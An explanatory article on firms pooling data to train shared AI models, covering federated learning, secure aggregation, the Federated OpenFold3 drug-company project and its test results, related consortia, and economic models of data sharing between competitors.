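# Data pooling between firms for AI training and its risks

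## What it means for firms to pool data for AI training

In data pooling for AI training, several independent firms use their separate stores of data to train one shared model. This appeals to firms that each hold some useful data but too little to train a good model alone.

Drug companies spend years working out, in the laboratory, the exact shape that a protein takes when a candidate drug sticks to it, and they keep many of these structures secret. Five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) each brought several thousand structures to a joint project, according to *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, an account by Apheris, the Berlin company that coordinated them. They trained a shared model on all of these structures without showing their own to the other four. Each firm trained the model on its own machines and sent out only the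 resulting changes to it.

Public data would not have been enough. The main public archive of protein structures holds more than 240,000, but only about 10,600, or roughly 4 percent, contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* puts the share that include drug-like molecules even lower, at about 2 percent. The five firms together added more than 20,000 structures. Apheris sells this kind of project and has reason to stress the gap, but the firms describe it the same way. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* reproduces a passage from *Nature* in which John Karanicolas of AbbVie says that the data missing from the public archive is exactly what companies have in-house.

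### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train the model, a computer runs it on an example with a known answer, such as a protein and a drug molecule whose joint structure a laboratory has measured. The computer compares the model's output with that answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. After enough rounds, the model also does well on cases outside the examples.

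The finished model runs without its training data, so a firm can benefit from data it has never seen. The model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for another purpose, whether or not they contributed to it.

A data pool is any arrangement in which two or more independent firms let their data be used to train a shared model. The data may move to a common server or stay where it is, as long as records from several firms affect the same model weights. A bank that trains a model on records from all its own branches is not pooling data, because the branches are not independent firms.

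A member is a firm whose data trains the shared model. The operator is the body that runs the pool. It may be neutral, with no data of its own in the pool, or it may be a member, which gives it a commercial interest in the other members' data.

### Four forms

Pools and their close relatives differ mainly in who governs them and who ends up with the model.

| Form | Who governs | Who receives the model | A pool in the strict sense? |
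|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The members jointly | The members | Yes |
| Accelerator network | One sponsor, usually a large firm | The sponsor and the smaller firms it admits | Yes |
| Software vendor | The vendor, through its terms of service | The vendor; customers get features that run on it | Yes, where one model draws on several customers' data |
| Intermediary | The intermediary, by separate contract with each firm | An outside model maker | Usually not |

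The AI Structural Biology Network, the consortium that ran the five-company project as its first initiative, now has nine drug companies, with Apheris as a neutral operator. Companies join one initiative at a time, so each initiative is a separate data pool. Those that take part receive the resulting model and own its weights. Four of the nine (AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson) are now training a second model, meant to predict how small molecules bind to their protein targets.

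Eli Lilly's TuneLab is an accelerator network that gives selected biotech companies the use of models Lilly trained on years of its own research data. Lilly expects training data in return, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly invites biotechs to use its new AI platform*. Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity* explains that the biotechs keep their raw data and send back model updates, which Lilly combines into an improved version for everyone.

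Most startup accelerators offer capital or computing credits, often in exchange for a share of the company, and are not known to pool their startups' data. Lilly's TuneLab programme is a documented exception, or at least a similar case. BiopharmaTrend's *Lilly offers biotechs access to AI models* describes TuneLab as part of Catalyze360, a wider scheme that also offers young companies venture capital and shared laboratory space.

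Many firms probably belong to the vendor form of pool without thinking of it as one. HubSpot, which sells software for managing sales and customer records, trains some models on a single customer's account, such as the one that forecasts that customer's sales. It pools data from many accounts to train others, including models that detect spam or predict whether a deal will close. The setting that allows this pooling is on by default, so a firm can join without doing anything. Similarly, Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, announced in *Data practices built for responsible AI* that from 17 August 2026 it would use customers' data to improve its apps and AI features for all customers.

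An intermediary gathers data from firms and passes it, in some form, to companies that make AI models. The San Francisco company micro1 does this with what it calls operational data (internal documents, project histories, customer records and written procedures). According to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026), micro1 removes identifying details from the data and uses it to build simulated workplaces where AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can practise. The firms that supply the data receive payment and keep ownership of the underlying records.

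Whether this counts as a pool is harder to decide. micro1's *Monetize your company's operational data* promises to process each firm's data separately, with no mixing between engagements, which makes the business look like a set of separate licences. But a laboratory could buy simulated workplaces built from twenty firms' records and train one model in all of them. Those firms' data would then shape the same weights, although the firms had no agreement with one another and would not receive the model. It seems best to treat the intermediary as a related market that can have the effects of a pool.

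### What a data pool is not

The closest arrangement with a similar name is the patent pool. The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, is a prominent one in AI. It announced its launch on 8 April 2026 with Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft on its board. Its members license each other their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build more specific products.

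Commentators disagree on whether SAIL is a patent pool. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a law firm's note, says it appears to be the first for foundation models. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, says it is not one, and notes that members pay no royalties, only an annual fee of $25,000. SAIL easily fits the broader definition in Marks & Clerk's *SAIL Foundation*, under which potential competitors agree to cross-license their patents on a particular technology, as sewing-machine makers did in the mid-nineteenth century and holders of video-compression and mobile-phone patents have done since.

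The label hardly matters for data pooling, because SAIL's members exchange permission to use patented inventions. Anyone can read a granted patent, and a licence lets them use the invention without being sued. Training data, by contrast, is valuable partly because it is secret, and outsiders lack access to it. Joining SAIL gives a company no data or model weights. The licence also excludes adaptations of foundation models to particular fields, and CMS notes that members must deal separately with other intellectual property, such as copyright.

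Because patents are public, outsiders can also work out what each firm contributed. Scherer cites an analysis of patent records in which IBM accounts for about 60 percent of the patents that qualify for SAIL's licence, Microsoft for about 32 percent and Anthropic for 0.3 percent. Nobody outside a data pool could work out each member's share of the data in this way, and even the members may struggle to.

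Sharing computing is different from pooling data. Firms that rent time on the same cluster of chips, or build one together, can each train a private model on their own data, without any firm's records being used to train another's model. Firms can also share a model without sharing computing. Apheris reports that in the drug companies' project, each of the five firms had its own 16 processors inside its own secure environment.

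Pooling also differs from an ordinary data deal between one holder and one user. In August 2026, Google outbid the data company Mercor with a $10 million offer for records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). micro1 made a competing bid the next month. A sale or licence like this has one source of data and one beneficiary, and payment completes the exchange. In a pool, each member both supplies and uses data, and its benefit depends on what the others contribute.

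### Why interest has grown

AI developers are short of data they can use, even though raw data is plentiful. *Rethinking AI data*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held more than 300 billion pages in early 2026. But more than 50 lawsuits over copyright and data protection have made copying from the web riskier, websites have put up barriers, and machine-written filler makes up a growing share of what remains. A great deal of valuable data stays on private servers because its holders worry about legal risk and confidentiality.

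The data is also scattered across firms, and the demand for AI agents has made this more of a problem. To train an agent for office work, a developer wants records of how people do the work, and these rarely reach the public web. 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial press, gives the example of a small fault in a company's systems. A support ticket records that an employee cannot log in, engineers argue about the cause in a chat channel, an email gives the fix, and the code repository shows the change. Together, these records can teach an agent how to solve the problem, but a single company has a limited number of such examples.

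There is now a market for such records. On 9 October 2026, micro1 said it would spend $1 billion over twelve months buying and licensing companies' operational data, with capital from the bank Citi and the lender Hercules Capital. Constantin reported payments from just over $100,000 for a basic partnership to more than $1 million for highly unusual data. micro1 also advertises a tier above $3 million. The $1 billion is planned spending, so it is better evidence of what micro1 and its financiers expect than of what firms have received.

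The value of completed deals is smaller but rising fast. Protege, a company that helps firms judge whether they can sell their internal data, had handled at least $100 million in deals by mid-August 2026, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025, 科创板日报 reports. SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups wind down, began selling their data in April and has handled more than 150 deals. One founder netted about $25,000 for his code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for his company's documents and messages.

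Healthy companies get offers too. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes pitches with one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million. The pitches also cite more than $45 billion in spending on private data by AI laboratories, but that figure comes from sales material and deserves little weight. Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after news of Warmly's sale to HubSpot, and Warmly declined.

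How much such data improves a model is less clear than the prices suggest. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* observed that no company has published tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives. Even if some buyers are overpaying, the market affects pools because a firm can now sell its records as well as keep or pool them. A pool therefore has to offer the firm something better than the sale price.

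### Where the risks lie

The risks of pooling turn on four questions: who sees what, who gets the model, who agreed, and who can check.

Keeping raw records in-house only partly limits what firms share, because they still exchange model updates and talk to each other. Before the five drug companies could train together, their scientists held joint technical discussions to agree on a shared data format, which structures to include, and quality thresholds. Such discussions seem harmless for protein structures, but would be less so for rivals pooling prices or sales forecasts. The finished model's weights may also reveal something about the training data.

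Access to the trained model determines who gains from the pool and who falls behind. In 2025 the drug consortium had no plans to share its model outside its membership, according to the *Nature* passage in Human Progress. Restricting access protects the members' investment, but it may leave a competitor outside the pool with no way to catch up. Wider access would make a capable model available to more users.

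A firm that agrees to pool its data is rarely the only party with something at stake. Its files contain records about its customers, both people and businesses, and often about its employees. Spirit's flight attendants objected through their union to the sale of the airline's records, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief on their behalf. Data companies usually reply that they remove personal details first, but that has not satisfied everyone. EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails* quotes its general counsel, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, who doubts that anonymising can fully solve the privacy problem.

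Pooled data is hardest to check when firms keep it most secret. In the drug companies' project, no one could examine the combined training data because it never existed in one place. Each firm validated its own data, and the others had to rely on that. A pool therefore depends on each member's provenance records, which describe where the data came from, on what terms, and what was done to it. An error discovered after training may be impossible to fix. HubSpot, for example, tells customers who opt out that it cannot delete their past data from models it has already trained.

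## How a model is trained on several firms' data

How much pool members can see of one another's records depends first on where the model is trained. Firms have three main options.

Firms can copy all their records to one server, where the operator trains the model as it would on a single firm's data. Pools run by software vendors usually work this way because the customers' records are already on the vendor's machines. Engineers can inspect all the records, remove duplicates and correct mistakes before training starts. But the operator can read everything, and a single break-in could expose every member's records.

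A locked environment, often sold as a "data clean room", reduces that exposure. The firms still send their confidential records to a third party, but the records go into a sealed computing system that runs only code the firms have approved. Nobody can browse the data, and only agreed results, such as the finished model's weights, can leave the system. The firms have to trust the third party to enforce these rules.

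Federated learning, the method the five drug companies used, keeps the records where they are and moves the model instead. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a system of this kind that runs Apheris' software. Each site keeps its training data in its own storage, inside its own isolated network. Only model parameters (weights) pass between the sites, through a central program called the Orchestrator.

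| Arrangement | What leaves the firm | Who could read the raw records | Who can check the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared server | All the records | Whoever runs the server | The operator, in full |
| Locked environment | All the records, into a sealed system | Nobody, if the third party's controls hold | The operator, through approved code only |
| Federated learning | Weights or changes to them | Only the firm that owns them | Each firm, for its own data |

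A pool can combine central data collection with federated training. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, a plan for organisations in several countries to train a common foundation model, lets a partner put some of its data into a central collection and keep the sensitive part local for federated training.

Federated learning is the natural choice for rival firms because no record leaves the company. But it makes training harder, because the firms' computers have to keep exchanging very large files.

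### One round of federated learning

The standard procedure, federated averaging, repeats the same round many times. Rittig and Kortmann (2025), in *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes*, set it out for chemical companies:

1. The server sends the current weights to every member.
2. Each member trains the model on its own data for a while, which changes the weights.
3. Each member sends its changed weights back to the server.
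4. The server averages them, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

The averaging rule is

new weights = Σ (n_k / N) · w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights that member k sends back, n_k is the number of training examples that member k holds, and N is the total for all members, so n_k / N is member k's share of the data. The sign Σ means that the server multiplies each member's weights by that member's share and adds up the results.

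Suppose three firms hold 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 examples, and after local training one particular weight is 0.40 in the first firm's copy, 0.50 in the second's and 0.70 in the third's. The new value is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 0.58, which is closer to the largest firm's value than the plain average of 0.53. The server does the same calculation for every weight in the model. The firms can also send only their change to each weight and get the same result, because they all started the round with the same values.

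One round is not enough, because each firm's training moves the weights towards values that suit its own data, and the first average may not work very well for any of them. Every firm then trains again from that average. Over many rounds, the weights should settle at values that give a low total error across all N examples, even though no computer ever holds all N.

Federated averaging works best when the firms' data sets resemble random samples from the same source, but in practice they rarely do. One chemical company may have worked mostly on small molecules and another on polymers. Their local training then changes the model in different ways, and the averaged model may settle slowly or favour the larger firm. Rittig and Kortmann note that federated averaging has often worked well in practice despite such differences. A firm can also train the finished model a little further on its own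 data to recover some of the performance lost through averaging.

Averaging models also requires the members' records to be of the same kind. Two firms that have measured the boiling points of different compounds can average their models directly, because both models take a compound as input and predict its boiling point. If one firm has boiling points and the other has the temperatures at which the same compounds catch fire, they need a different method. A supplier and a manufacturer that each hold part of the record of one product have the same problem.

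### Hiding each member's update

In the procedure above, the server receives each member's weights separately. Its operator could therefore study how one firm's data changed the model, which can reveal information about that data. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the operator learn only the sum of the members' weights.

For example, suppose three members' updates to one weight are 3, 5 and 10. Before sending anything, the members agree on secret numbers, called masks, that add up to zero: +7, −4 and −3. Each member adds its mask to its update. The operator receives 10, 1 and 7, which add up to 18, the same total as the true updates. The operator cannot tell from the first member's 10 alone whether the true update was 3, 30 or −300.

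The members can produce such masks without trusting anyone to hand them out. Each pair of members agrees on a random number, which one adds to its mask and the other subtracts. If the first and second members pick 5, the first and third pick 2, and the second and third pick 1, the masks are 5 + 2 = 7, −5 + 1 = −4, and −2 − 1 = −3. Each number is added once and subtracted once, so the masks always sum to zero. For a weighted average, each member multiplies its weights by its number of examples before adding the mask, and the operator divides the total by N.

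In a pool of two, masking cannot hide the members' updates from each other, because either member can subtract its own update from the total to recover the other's. If a member's connection fails after the others have added their masks, the masks no longer cancel, so the system needs a way to repair the sum. The operator also cannot check individual updates for errors or sabotage, because it cannot see them.

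Companies that advertise federated learning do not always say whether they use secure aggregation. Apheris, for example, describes the aggregation in its drug-company project as privacy-preserving but does not name secure aggregation in its account of the run.

### The Federated OpenFold3 run

That project, the Federated OpenFold3 Initiative, shows what companies must do to carry out the procedure. OpenFold3 is an open reconstruction of AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the joint shape of a protein and the molecules that attach to it. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University led the work. According to Science News, companies may use OpenFold3 commercially, whereas DeepMind restricts AlphaFold3 to non-commercial users.

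The drug companies started with a preview version of OpenFold3, already trained on public structures, and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on new examples. The project began with two companies and grew to five. Robin Röhm, Apheris' chief executive, told Science News in October 2025 that each would use about 4,000 to 8,000 pairs of proteins and drugs. The final count was 20,167 structures, according to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*.

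Getting the data into the same form was the hardest part of the training, according to 网易's *药企的私有数据，正在成为AI药物研发最强燃料* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a news report in *Nature*. The firms' file formats, naming rules and annotations differed. Apheris and the researchers built a common process to convert them, and when one company ran into an unusual case, the others could use the same fix. The firms also needed a rule for dividing their structures into training and test sets without showing them to each other. Without such a rule, one firm might have trained the model on a structure that another was keeping back for the test.

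Rehearsals revealed a memory leak that would have ruined the real run. The coordinating computer had a little less free memory after each round, until its operating system shut the program down. Apheris traced the leak to a component of NVIDIA FLARE, the open-source software it uses for federated training, and contributed a fix.

The real run lasted close to a month and used 80 Nvidia H100 chips, 16 from each company. The companies' security rules allowed only outgoing connections, so their machines had to start every connection with the Orchestrator.

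The slow network limited how often the server could average the members' weights. The members exchanged weights after every 10 training steps of eight batches each, so each company's copy of the model trained on 80 batches of its own data between averages. In an illustration of such a run, Apheris gives the size of an update as roughly 2 GB, which would be about 500 million numbers at four bytes each. It writes the network limit as "10 mb/s", so sending one update would take a little over three minutes if that means megabytes, or nearly half an hour if it means megabits.

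Before the run, Apheris compared federated averaging with DiLoCo, a newer method that needs fewer exchanges, on two open models, OpenFold3 and Boltz-1. The team used preliminary experiments like these to decide how often to average.

The run was synchronous: no round could end until all five updates had arrived. Apheris chose this so that companies with faster machines would not have more influence on the model, but it meant that each round took as long as the slowest company needed. In Apheris' illustration, four companies finish a step in two minutes and the fifth takes 24 seconds longer. The others spend 40 minutes waiting over 100 rounds, and more than three hours over 500. In the early runs the speed of the companies' connections varied a good deal, and engineers from the companies, AWS and Apheris had to find and remove the bottleneck.

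The five companies had to reserve the same month of computing in advance because leaving 80 chips idle is expensive. A company that had not finished its security approvals and tests in time had to wait for the next cycle.

Apheris advertises that all this took under ten weeks. On its page about the drug companies' network, it counts from the first federated training run, but on a product page it counts from when the companies signed the contract. Neither count includes the earlier negotiations, which presumably took some time because the five companies are rivals.

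### How much more accurate the model became

For the test, the companies held back 1,056 of their private structures, picked from projects unlikely to appear in another member's training data. The model predicted how each drug molecule sits in its protein, and the companies compared its predictions with the laboratory measurements in two ways.

The first measure, PL-lDDT, scores how well a prediction preserves the distances between protein and drug atoms that lie close together in the measured structure. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a prediction passes at 0.8 or above.

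The second, bisyRMSD, measures how far the drug's predicted position is from its true one. A program lays the predicted binding pocket over the measured one and finds the distance between each atom of the drug and its true place. It squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root. A prediction passes if the result is at most 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre), a little more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms, which is about 1.5 ångströms.

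| Model | Passed on the contact surface | Passed on the drug's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 preview, before the joint training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Boltz-2, the strongest public model in the test | about 40.9% | about 36.5% |
| The jointly trained model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The new model's lead over Boltz-2 is about 11.2 percentage points on the first measure and 10.3 on the second. Apheris' network page gives the lead as 11 points on both measures in one place, and as 11 and 10 in another. The second version matches the scores. In relative terms, the new model passes more than 25% more often than Boltz-2 on either measure. With more than a thousand test structures, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

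To test whether the joint model beat its competitors only because it had seen newer public structures, the team trained a control model from the same starting point on public data up to November 2025, with no private structures. NetEase reports that the control did clearly worse than the joint model, so the private data accounts for the difference.

That does not show whether the firms needed each other, since a company could have fine-tuned OpenFold3 on its own structures and kept the result to itself. Apheris reports that the joint model beat every model trained on a single partner's data, which is the comparison that matters most for pooling. Its network page does not give the margin, which a firm deciding whether to join would want to know. Gabriele Corso, the chief executive of Boltz, the company behind Boltz-2, found the result plausible, according to 网易, because his company had seen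 clear improvements when it fine-tuned models on drug companies' private data. But this supports the value of private data in general, and a firm can get some of that value without pooling.

The model was unexpectedly better at predicting how proteins attach to one another, which the team had not tried to improve. Its pass rate on 443 protein complexes was 62.6 percent, compared with around 40 percent for the public reference model.

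There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Apheris sells the platform that the companies used, and it now markets a product called Foundry that it says brings together capabilities from its federated networks. Outsiders cannot repeat the test, because the structures are secret and the members own the weights. The team has not published scores on the usual public benchmarks or compared the model with the newest generation of competitors, so outsiders cannot tell where it ranks among the best models. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so the results give little idea of how well the model would work for a sixth company.

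The test seems to have been hard. AlphaFold3 puts more than 75 percent of drug-like molecules in the right place on a popular public benchmark, and Boltz-2 does about as well. On the companies' own structures, Boltz-2 placed about 36.5 percent correctly. Researchers in Basel found a likely reason in 2025. When they altered key parts of protein structures, the predictions of models of this type barely changed. According to 网易, they concluded that the models had largely memorised their training data and had not learned the underlying physics. If so, more varied training data should help, and the joint model's results suggest that it does.

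The joint model still misplaces the drug more than half the time. Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold executive committee, told Science News in 2025 that OpenFold3 is "a starting point" and that people should not expect dramatic changes in drug discovery yet.

### Other attempts

Ten drug companies, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, had already used federated learning to train a model together in the MELLODDY project. The project ran from 2019 to 2022 with money from the European Union's Innovative Medicines Initiative. The model was a simple neural network that took a coded summary of a small molecule's structure and predicted how the molecule would behave in the body and which biological targets it would act on.

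MELLODDY had twice as many members as the newer OpenFold3 project but a less striking result. Rittig and Kortmann credit it with better predictions than the companies' own models, and with useful predictions for a wider range of molecules. 网易 reports that people in the industry generally considered the gains small. It attributes the OpenFold3 project's larger gains to a better base model, more mature engineering and improved federated methods. That explanation is plausible, but the two projects predicted different things and used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly. MELLODDY's main achievement was to show that ten rivals could train a model together.

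Neither project could compare federated learning with ordinary training on the combined data, because the companies never combined it. Rittig and Kortmann made this comparison by dividing data on chemical mixtures and on a distillation column among imaginary firms. The federated models were significantly more accurate than those each firm trained alone, and could come close to models trained on all the data together. Real firms' data would be messier, and Rittig and Kortmann warn that in practice firms will not have the combined data used in this comparison.

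*CoM3eT* (Schäfer, Geissler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which several German university hospitals used federated learning to further train a model for analysing medical images. The training ran over ordinary internet connections on consumer-grade hardware, and the resulting model performed about as well as one trained on pooled data.

Schäfer and colleagues used a quite different method from the drug companies'. They consider it impractical to send a whole large model back and forth every round, so they froze the biggest part of theirs, which turns an image into numbers. They trained only the remaining layers, which hold less than 2.5 percent of the weights. This didn't reduce accuracy on their test tasks, where the average score was 0.839, compared with 0.833 when they trained the whole model. Because the frozen part never changes, a hospital can also run its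 images through it once and store the results. Smaller firms without 16 H100s might find this example more useful, although the method depends on starting with a model that already suits the task.

Tapestry, a project of the AI Alliance, tested what happens when the partners have very different computers. The Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, published the first results on 1 September 2026, from training runs across India, Australia and the United States. Participants included BharatGen in India and Monash University in Australia. Most participants are research bodies, so the runs are weak evidence of how competing firms would behave, but firms would face the same engineering problems.

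Halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse when the total amount of training stayed the same. This matters for any pool with slow connections. The drug companies averaged their weights every 10 steps because doing it more often was not practical, and they may have lost some accuracy as a result.

The sites in Tapestry waited for one another only up to a set limit. When one went offline, the others continued with the latest update they had, so a failure at one site did not stop the run. But the Indian site had more computing power and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished training on its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates, in effect training largely alone. The drug companies avoided this by making every member wait for the others and giving each the same number of chips.

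One part of the Tapestry work failed. The partners trained a model further on material from particular cultures, hoping that it would reflect those cultures' values. The model's answers to surveys about values changed, but its behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly. This failure was unrelated to where the data was stored. A pool can successfully train a model on its members' data and still not get the behaviour it wanted, and whether anyone notices depends on how they test the model.

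### What holds firms back in practice

Most academic work on federated learning concerns technical problems like these. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, argue that researchers are largely working on the wrong ones. ("Cross-silo" means between organisations rather than between millions of phones.) They interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and compared the problems these people raised with those in the 200 most cited papers on the subject.

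The papers dealt mostly with reducing communication and coping with differences between data sets. Few interviewees named communication as a major obstacle. The interviewees talked about potential members who had never heard of federated learning, the lack of suitable platforms, and not knowing what privacy law required. Projects most often broke down when organisations negotiated over infrastructure costs, privacy and incentives. An interviewee from a healthcare platform company said the main bottlenecks were "often organizational or contractual rather than technical".

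According to one paper, researchers may have carried over their priorities from work on phones, where large technology companies had invested heavily and described their problems in detail. Hospitals and banks have smaller budgets, and what one group agrees on rarely applies to another.

Only four of the study's 21 interviewees worked for organisations that own data and would use the model. The others built platforms or did research. The study therefore includes little from firms that considered federated learning and declined, even though those firms would know best what put them off.

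The OpenFold3 run mostly supports the critique. Much of Apheris' account concerns security approvals, data standards and scheduling, and each company had to complete a checklist of such requirements before it could begin. But the interviewees' view of communication may be becoming outdated. Many earlier projects trained small models that were easy to send. In the OpenFold3 run, the network limited how often the companies could average their models, and Tapestry's results suggest that the frequency of averaging has a large effect on quality. As firms move to larger models, some of the research on communication should become useful to them.

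### When pooling beats training alone

A firm considering a pool should compare the joint model with the best one it could build by itself, which today usually means a public model fine-tuned on its own records. Many impressive figures come from comparisons with a weaker baseline. Rittig and Kortmann describe a measure from Heyndrickx and colleagues that uses the firm's own model as the baseline. It is the share of the gap between that model and a perfect one that joint training closed. If a firm's own model is right 60 percent of the time and the joint model 70 percent, the pool has closed a quarter of the gap.

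Compared with the public OpenFold3 preview, the OpenFold3 project also closed about a quarter of the gap on both accuracy measures. The figure must be lower when the baseline is each company's own fine-tuned model, unless fine-tuning alone did not improve accuracy.

The evidence so far suggests that pooling helps most when each firm has some good data on the same problem but not enough alone, and the firms' records cover different cases. Protein structures fit these conditions well because each company had studied different proteins and drugs, yet all the structures contain the same kind of information. If five firms had all measured the same few hundred molecules, pooling would have given the model five times the records but little new information.

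Pooling cannot create data that no one has. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) says that the whole industry has too few observations of how drugs move through a living body and whether they work in patients. Combining existing data does not help much there, and firms would do better to pay for new experiments.

New public data could also overtake a pool. OpenBind, a project that the British government launched in 2025, aims to measure more than 500,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules within five years and publish them all, about 25 times as many as the five companies pooled. OpenBind released its first data and model in August 2026. If it comes close to its target, a consortium's private advantage in this field may last only a few years, though the companies would still have structures from their own projects that no public laboratory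 would think to measure.

Members of a pool also benefit unevenly. In a pool of about 20,000 structures, a company that contributes 4,000 gets a model trained on 16,000 it did not have, while one that contributes 8,000 gains only 12,000 and has given its rivals twice as many. The engineering is getting easier, but BioCentury's *Federated learning requires more than big tech infrastructure* (2026) describes it as an open question how many companies will contribute their most valuable data when other members benefit from the result.

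## Why competing firms share data or hold it back

A firm that puts its data into a pool improves both its own model and its rivals' models. It keeps the data but may lose the advantage that the data gave it.

Pooling data tends to help most among firms that serve the same customers, which are also the firms most able to take customers from each other. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* that such firms have nearly the same prediction problems, so each firm's records are directly useful to the others.

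The danger of sharing data with competitors varies between industries. A traveller may notice within minutes whether a booking site's recommendations are good, whereas a drug company's customers never see its protein model, and a better prediction takes years of laboratory and clinical work to lead to a sale. This probably made it easier for drug companies to agree on the OpenFold3 project than it would be for booking sites to agree to pool their data.

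### The dilemma in numbers

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) present a simple mathematical model of the dilemma in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*. Firm i has N_i records, some its own and some from other firms. Its precision, P(N_i), is the chance that a customer who visits the firm accepts its offer. Precision depends only on the number of records and rises with that number.

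A new customer first chooses which firm to visit. The chance that she picks firm i is the firm's market share:

share_i = P(N_i)^r / (Σ P(N_j)^r + P₀)

The sum covers all the firms in the agreement, and P₀ stands for the attraction of firms outside it. The number r measures how strongly customers respond to quality. With r = 1, a firm that is twice as precise attracts twice as many customers, and with r = 2 it attracts four times as many. The firm's profit is then

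profit_i = share_i × P(N_i)

which is the chance that a new customer buys from firm i. Receiving a rival's data raises the firm's precision, but giving data in return may lower its market share.

In an example we calculated from these formulas, P(N) = N/(N + 500), with N in thousands of records, r = 1 and no outside firms. Firm A has 100,000 records and firm B has 400,000. Without sharing, their precisions are 0.167 and 0.444, B has 73 percent of the market, and profits are about 0.045 for A and 0.323 for B. If they share everything, both have 500,000 records, a precision of 0.5 and half the market, so each makes 0.25. A's profit more than quintuples, but B's falls by 23 percent, so B refuses to share.

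B's refusal keeps the two firms' combined profit at 0.369, when full sharing would have raised it to 0.5. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that full sharing always gives the highest combined profit. A could in principle pay B out of its gain, but their model leaves out such payments.

Strong outside competitors can make B willing to share. If there are two other firms, each with a precision of 0.5, full sharing raises B's profit slightly, from 0.123 to 0.125, because A now takes many of its new customers from those firms. One researcher whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed likewise suggested that two small competitors might have good reason to join forces against a larger one.

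### A contract with equal gains

A contract is Pareto-optimal if no other contract would make one firm better off without making another worse off. In this model, this holds exactly when at least one firm receives all the other firms' data. If no firm has all the data, each can receive a little more, in amounts that raise every firm's precision by the same percentage. Their relative market shares then stay the same and all their profits rise. Once a firm has all the data, its precision can't rise further, so it can only lose when a rival improves.

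A firm may refuse to sign a Pareto-optimal contract. Full sharing is Pareto-optimal, but B refuses it. A contract that gives A everything and B nothing is also Pareto-optimal.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues therefore look for contracts that raise every firm's profit by the same percentage. The ratio of two firms' profits is (P_i/P_j)^(r+1), so equal gains require their precisions to rise by the same percentage. The best such contract gives the largest firm all the data and gives each other firm just enough to keep pace:

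P(N_i) = P(n_i) × P(n_total) / P(n_largest)

n_i is the number of records that firm i had before sharing, n_largest is the largest firm's number, and n_total is the total for all firms. The formula doesn't include r or P₀, so firms that disagree about how customers behave can still agree on how much data to exchange.

In the example, B receives all of A's records, which raises its precision by 12.5 percent, from 0.444 to 0.5. A's precision must also rise by 12.5 percent, from 0.167 to 0.1875, which takes a total of about 115,000 records. A therefore receives only about 15,000 of B's 400,000 records, and both firms' profits rise by 12.5 percent.

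| Arrangement | A's records afterwards | B's records afterwards | A's profit | B's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0.045 | 0.323 | 0.369 |
| Full sharing | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| One-for-one swap | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.104 | 0.318 | 0.422 |
| Equal-gain contract | 115,000 | 500,000 | 0.051 | 0.364 | 0.415 |

The one-for-one swap follows a rule that Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* for settings without payments, such as research consortia. Each pair of members exchanges equal numbers of records, as many as the member with fewer has. The rule encourages members to collect data, since a member that collects less also receives less. But in the example, the firms also compete. Each receives 100,000 records, which are worth more to A, the firm that started with fewer.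 A's profit more than doubles, and B's falls by 1.6 percent.

The equal-gain contract holds the firms' relative market shares fixed, so B need not fear that its data will help A catch up. This suits the firms, but customers may do better under full sharing because the contract keeps A a weak competitor by design. In the example, about 41 percent of new customers find an offer they accept, compared with 37 percent without sharing and 50 percent with full sharing. An agreement that preserves rivals' relative positions may also interest antitrust authorities.

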